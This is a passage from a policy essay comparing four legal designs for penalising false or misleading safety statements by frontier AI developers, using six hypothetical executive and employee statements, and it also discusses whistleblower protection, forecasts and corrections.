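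Rules about present and past facts are easier to apply than rules about promises, because a court can check whether a test took place. If the law punished companies for every broken promise, they would make fewer promises or vaguer ones. Legislators could instead require companies to say when they abandon a promise, or they could turn the promise into a legal duty. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, one of the three federal bills, prefer a legal duty. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the aim is that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". The draft would require models to meet government safety standards. Executives could still mislead people about whether their models met those standards, so a ban on false statements would remain useful.

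Most of these rules leave enforcement to an attorney general. A New York State Senate bill puts an office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of implementing its rules, and that office might develop more expertise. The July FRONTIER Act would let the US Attorney General sue, along with any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the bill's incident reports. A state's case would pause while a federal case over the same violations was under way. Private suits don't depend on any official's priorities, but competitors and political opponents could use them to harass a company. Few members of the public could show that a false statement about catastrophic risk had cost them money.

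A fixed penalty is predictable, and honest speakers can bear the risk of it more easily, but it shrinks relative to revenue as a company grows. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million and 0.002% for one that makes $50 billion. If the maximum were 3% of revenue, as in the EU's AI Act, those companies could owe $15 million and $1.5 billion. The July FRONTIER Act instead counts each day of a continuing violation separately, at up to $1 million a day. A company that knowingly left a false sentence in place for nine days might owe $9 million, so it has a strong reason to correct the sentence on the first day.

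### Four designs

All four designs below apply to large frontier developers, cover the same subjects as SB 53's clause on false statements, and leave enforcement to the state attorney general. The second follows published proposals, and the others are illustrations based partly on existing rules.

The **officer clause** keeps California's ban on materially false or misleading statements, its good-faith exception and its $1 million maximum penalty, and adds a sentence: "A public statement by an officer, or by anyone speaking at the developer's request, is a statement of the developer, in any medium and whether or not it promotes a product." The company would pay the penalty, not the officer. A court would probably attribute a chief executive's interview to the company anyway, so the main benefit is that executives would know the rule before they spoke, and the state wouldn't have to spend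 the first year of a case arguing about whether the statement was the company's.

**The certificate.** A senior officer signs each system card and each confidential summary of internal risks that the company sends to the state. The officer declares that they have read the document and questioned the testers, and that they know of no material falsehood or misleading omission. An officer who knows that this declaration is false, or is reckless about whether it is true, pays a personal penalty. The heads of listed companies already sign a similar declaration for financial reports.

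Legislators have proposed several versions of this for AI. The April 2024 text of SB 1047, a bill Governor Newsom later vetoed, required an annual certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior (California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). The Legislature acknowledged in its summary that this would expand the crime of perjury. Senator Wiener removed the criminal penalties that August, after critics attacked them. Certifying compliance is also harder than certifying a report, because the officer must judge what the law required as well as what the company did.

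The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would prohibit materially false statements, and omissions of material facts, in a developer's certification to the state's attorney general. Anthropic's milder proposal would have each company name the officer mainly responsible for its safety framework and confirm, before releasing a frontier model, that it had put the framework into practice. For the largest developers, the July FRONTIER Act would instead require an independent assessor to certify that its report was accurate and omitted nothing material. An independent assessor has less reason to lie for the company, but is also less likely to know what the chief executive knew.

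**The register.** A state office keeps a public register of safety commitments. When a company or one of its officers publicly promises something that outsiders could check, the company must register the promise within 14 days. The entry must state what the company will do, by when, how anyone could tell whether it did, and what exceptions apply. If the company changes or drops the commitment, it must announce this and give its reasons within seven days of the decision, both in the register and wherever it made the original promise. The law penalises a company for failing to register a promise or announce a change, but not for breaking the promise.

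SB 53 already makes large developers announce and justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but not to promises they make elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's public registry would list developers, not their commitments. Private groups fill some of the gap. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that companies seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

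*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, collects inconsistent statements and broken promises. An official register would need a narrower scope, as one entry shows. It contrasts Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with lobbying against the enforcement of AI safety standards in California. Someone could sincerely fear AI and still dislike a particular law, though readers may find the combination hypocritical. Officials shouldn't rule on such cases, so the register includes only promises.

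Under a **duty to correct**, a company must publish a correction within five working days after an officer, or the employee responsible for a statement, learns that a material factual statement by the company or an officer was false or misleading when made. The correction must appear on a permanent corrections page and, as far as possible, where the original appeared. Missing the deadline violates the law even if the original mistake was innocent.

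Securities law contains a similar idea. In *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990), a federal appeals court said that a company has a duty to correct a disclosure if it learns that the disclosure was misleading when made. California's SB 53 is less demanding. A developer that learns more about a safety incident after reporting it "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to.

### Statements A to F under each design

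The facts behind each statement are the same as before:

- **A** ("Tested by independent experts"): two outside biologists tested only an early version for weapons risks, and found a weakness.
- **B** ("The safeguards required by our safety framework were in place at release"): a filter was missing from the business service. The team had tested only the app and discovered the gap after nine days.
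- **C** ("We will give a fifth of our computing power to safety research"): the chief executive had a real plan in March, but the company abandoned it in August.
- **D** ("Safety is our first priority"): the chief executive had instructed staff in writing that launch dates come before safety reviews.
- **E** ("Nobody here knows how to control the next model"): several of the engineer's colleagues believe they do know.
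- **F** ("If a model crossed a danger threshold, we would pause"): the executive knew the board had decided a month earlier to keep training if a competitor was close behind.

| Statement | Officer clause | Certificate | Register | Duty to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**, advertisement | Violation if readers take it as a claim about catastrophic risk | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Correction due, on the same condition |
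| **B**, system card | Probably a violation | Officer liable only if they knew or were reckless | Doesn't apply, because the company hasn't changed its commitment | Correction due within five working days of the discovery |
| **C**, interview | No violation in March | Doesn't apply | Violation if the company didn't register the promise in March or announce the change in August | No correction due, because the plan was real in March |
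| **D**, social media post | Probably no violation | Doesn't apply | Too vague to register | Probably no correction due |
| **E**, employee's post | No violation | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | No correction due |
| **F**, testimony | Violation, unless the right to petition protects the company | Doesn't apply | Company must register the promise and its exceptions | Correction due, with the same constitutional doubt |

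None of the designs is likely to penalise statement D, the slogan. To penalise it, a legislator would have to let officials decide what a company's real priorities are, and few companies have priorities simple enough for that. The written instruction would still be useful evidence against a more specific claim.

Statement A adds little to the case for a new rule, because an advertisement is already the company's own statement and ordinary advertising law is better suited to it.

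The designs give different results for statement B because they assign blame for different failures. Under the officer clause, the company is at fault for publishing the sentence without testing both services. Under the certificate, the signing officer's liability depends on what they asked and what the team answered. An officer who asked whether the filter worked in both services and was wrongly told yes isn't liable, but one who signed after being told "we only checked the app" probably is. The duty to correct allows for mistakes and limits how long they last, but a company can avoid it by never looking for them. It would therefore work better alongside the certificate, which requires someone to look for mistakes.

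Only the register deals with statement C. The company could still take the chips away in August without paying anything, but it would have to say so while researchers could still look for other jobs and legislators could still respond. Anthropic would have had little trouble following this rule when it dropped its commitment to pause, because it published the change and its reasons on the same day. OpenAI would have had more trouble registering its 2023 pledge, because it would have had to settle what the 20% meant and who would receive it.

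The obvious way to avoid the register is to make only promises that no one can check. A chief executive who has to file a form after saying "a fifth of our computing power" may say "a lot more computing power" next time. That would be a loss, because precise promises are the useful ones. The register also would not catch a lie that sounded sincere. If the chief executive never meant statement C, the state would need the officer clause to penalise what was said in the interview.

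Statement F is the most serious lie of the six, and the certificate doesn't cover it, because nobody signs an answer given at a hearing. Certificates make documents more reliable, but an executive who wants to mislead people can do it in a statement that nobody has to sign. Still, if an officer had signed a report describing the board's decision, investigators could compare it with the testimony.

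The officer clause covers statement F in principle, but the company would argue that a state can't penalise it for what its executive told Congress. The register avoids part of this problem. To comply, the company would have to register either a promise to pause without exceptions, which would be a new false statement made outside the hearing, or the exception for competitors, which would let senators see that the testimony was wrong. The company could object to being forced to speak, but courts have been more tolerant of laws that make companies publish their existing policies than of laws that demand opinions.

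An executive who has just lied to a committee is unlikely to volunteer a correction. The duty to correct could still help, because it falls on the company. Once the other officers who attended the board meeting hear about the testimony, they will know it was false, and their silence will put the company in breach. That would give them a reason to send the committee a letter they might otherwise not have written.

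### Employees' warnings

Under the officer clause, the rule doesn't cover the engineer who posted statement E, because she isn't an officer and nobody asked her to post. Her employer might still restrict what she posts, out of caution. The statute could reduce this risk by stating that an employee's unprompted personal post never counts as the developer's statement, and that a company can't cite the law as a reason to review such posts.

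She would also need protection if she reported an executive's false claim. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the research organisation LawAI, explains that California law protects any employee, not only safety staff, who reports a misleading statement to the authorities. But the fine for retaliating is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for the false statement. A company that thought only about fines would find it cheaper to silence the employee than to risk the penalty for the false statement. LawAI notes that a lawsuit by the employee could be a stronger deterrent. A legislator adopting any of the four designs could also raise the fine for retaliation to match the penalty for the false statement, and protect contractors and outside evaluators, whom SB 53 leaves out.

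The certificate could help or hurt safety staff. An officer who faces a personal penalty may want to hear about every problem before signing, or may prefer that nobody put problems in writing. To discourage officers from keeping problems off paper, the rule could require them to attach any written objections from the testing team to the confidential copy sent to the state. An officer would then look suspicious if a team of worried researchers sent no objections for two years.

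With the duty to correct, an internal warning could start the five-day clock, so the company would have to investigate it promptly. But LawAI points out that SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous internal channel if they act in good faith, while protecting them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Someone who reported an honest but weakly supported suspicion could therefore be left unprotected if the company identified them. A duty to correct depends on people raising doubts before they have proof, so good faith should be enough for protection too. The register needs a similar rule, because employees will often be the first to know that a company has quietly dropped a promise.

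### Honest forecasts

Executives should be able to say that they expect AI to become dangerous, or safe, without risking a penalty if they are wrong. The officer clause could apply the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* test for opinions to forecasts as well. A chief executive could then give a sincere estimate of the chance of disaster, whether 25% or 1%, but couldn't claim that it came from a study that didn't exist.

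In a signed report, the officer could certify the test results and separately label any prediction as a judgement, giving the main reasons for it. The register would cover only things a company can choose to do, so it would include "we will publish our test results by June" but exclude forecasts such as "we will know how to control these models by 2030". The duty to correct would also exclude forecasts, since one that turns out wrong wasn't necessarily false when the executive made it. For the same reason, the company wouldn't have to correct a careful claim that later research undermined.

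### Corrections

A company that admits a mistake gives its opponents evidence, so lawyers may advise it to say nothing. Federal rules of evidence already address a similar problem with repairs. If a visitor trips on a broken stair and sues, the visitor generally can't use the owner's later repair to prove negligence, partly because owners might otherwise leave stairs broken. A truthfulness rule could likewise prevent the state from using a prompt correction as proof that the original statement was careless. If a company announces in the register that it has dropped a promise, the announcement shouldn't count as proof that the company never meant to keep it, and an officer should be able to amend a certificate without admitting fault.

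The rule could go further and waive the penalty for an honest mistake that the company corrects before anyone complains. For statement B, this would give the company a good reason to fix the system card on the ninth day instead of waiting to see whether anyone noticed.

Deliberate lies shouldn't get the same treatment. If they did, the executive who gave statement F could mislead the committee on Monday, let it vote on Wednesday and have the company correct the record on Friday, with no penalty for anyone.
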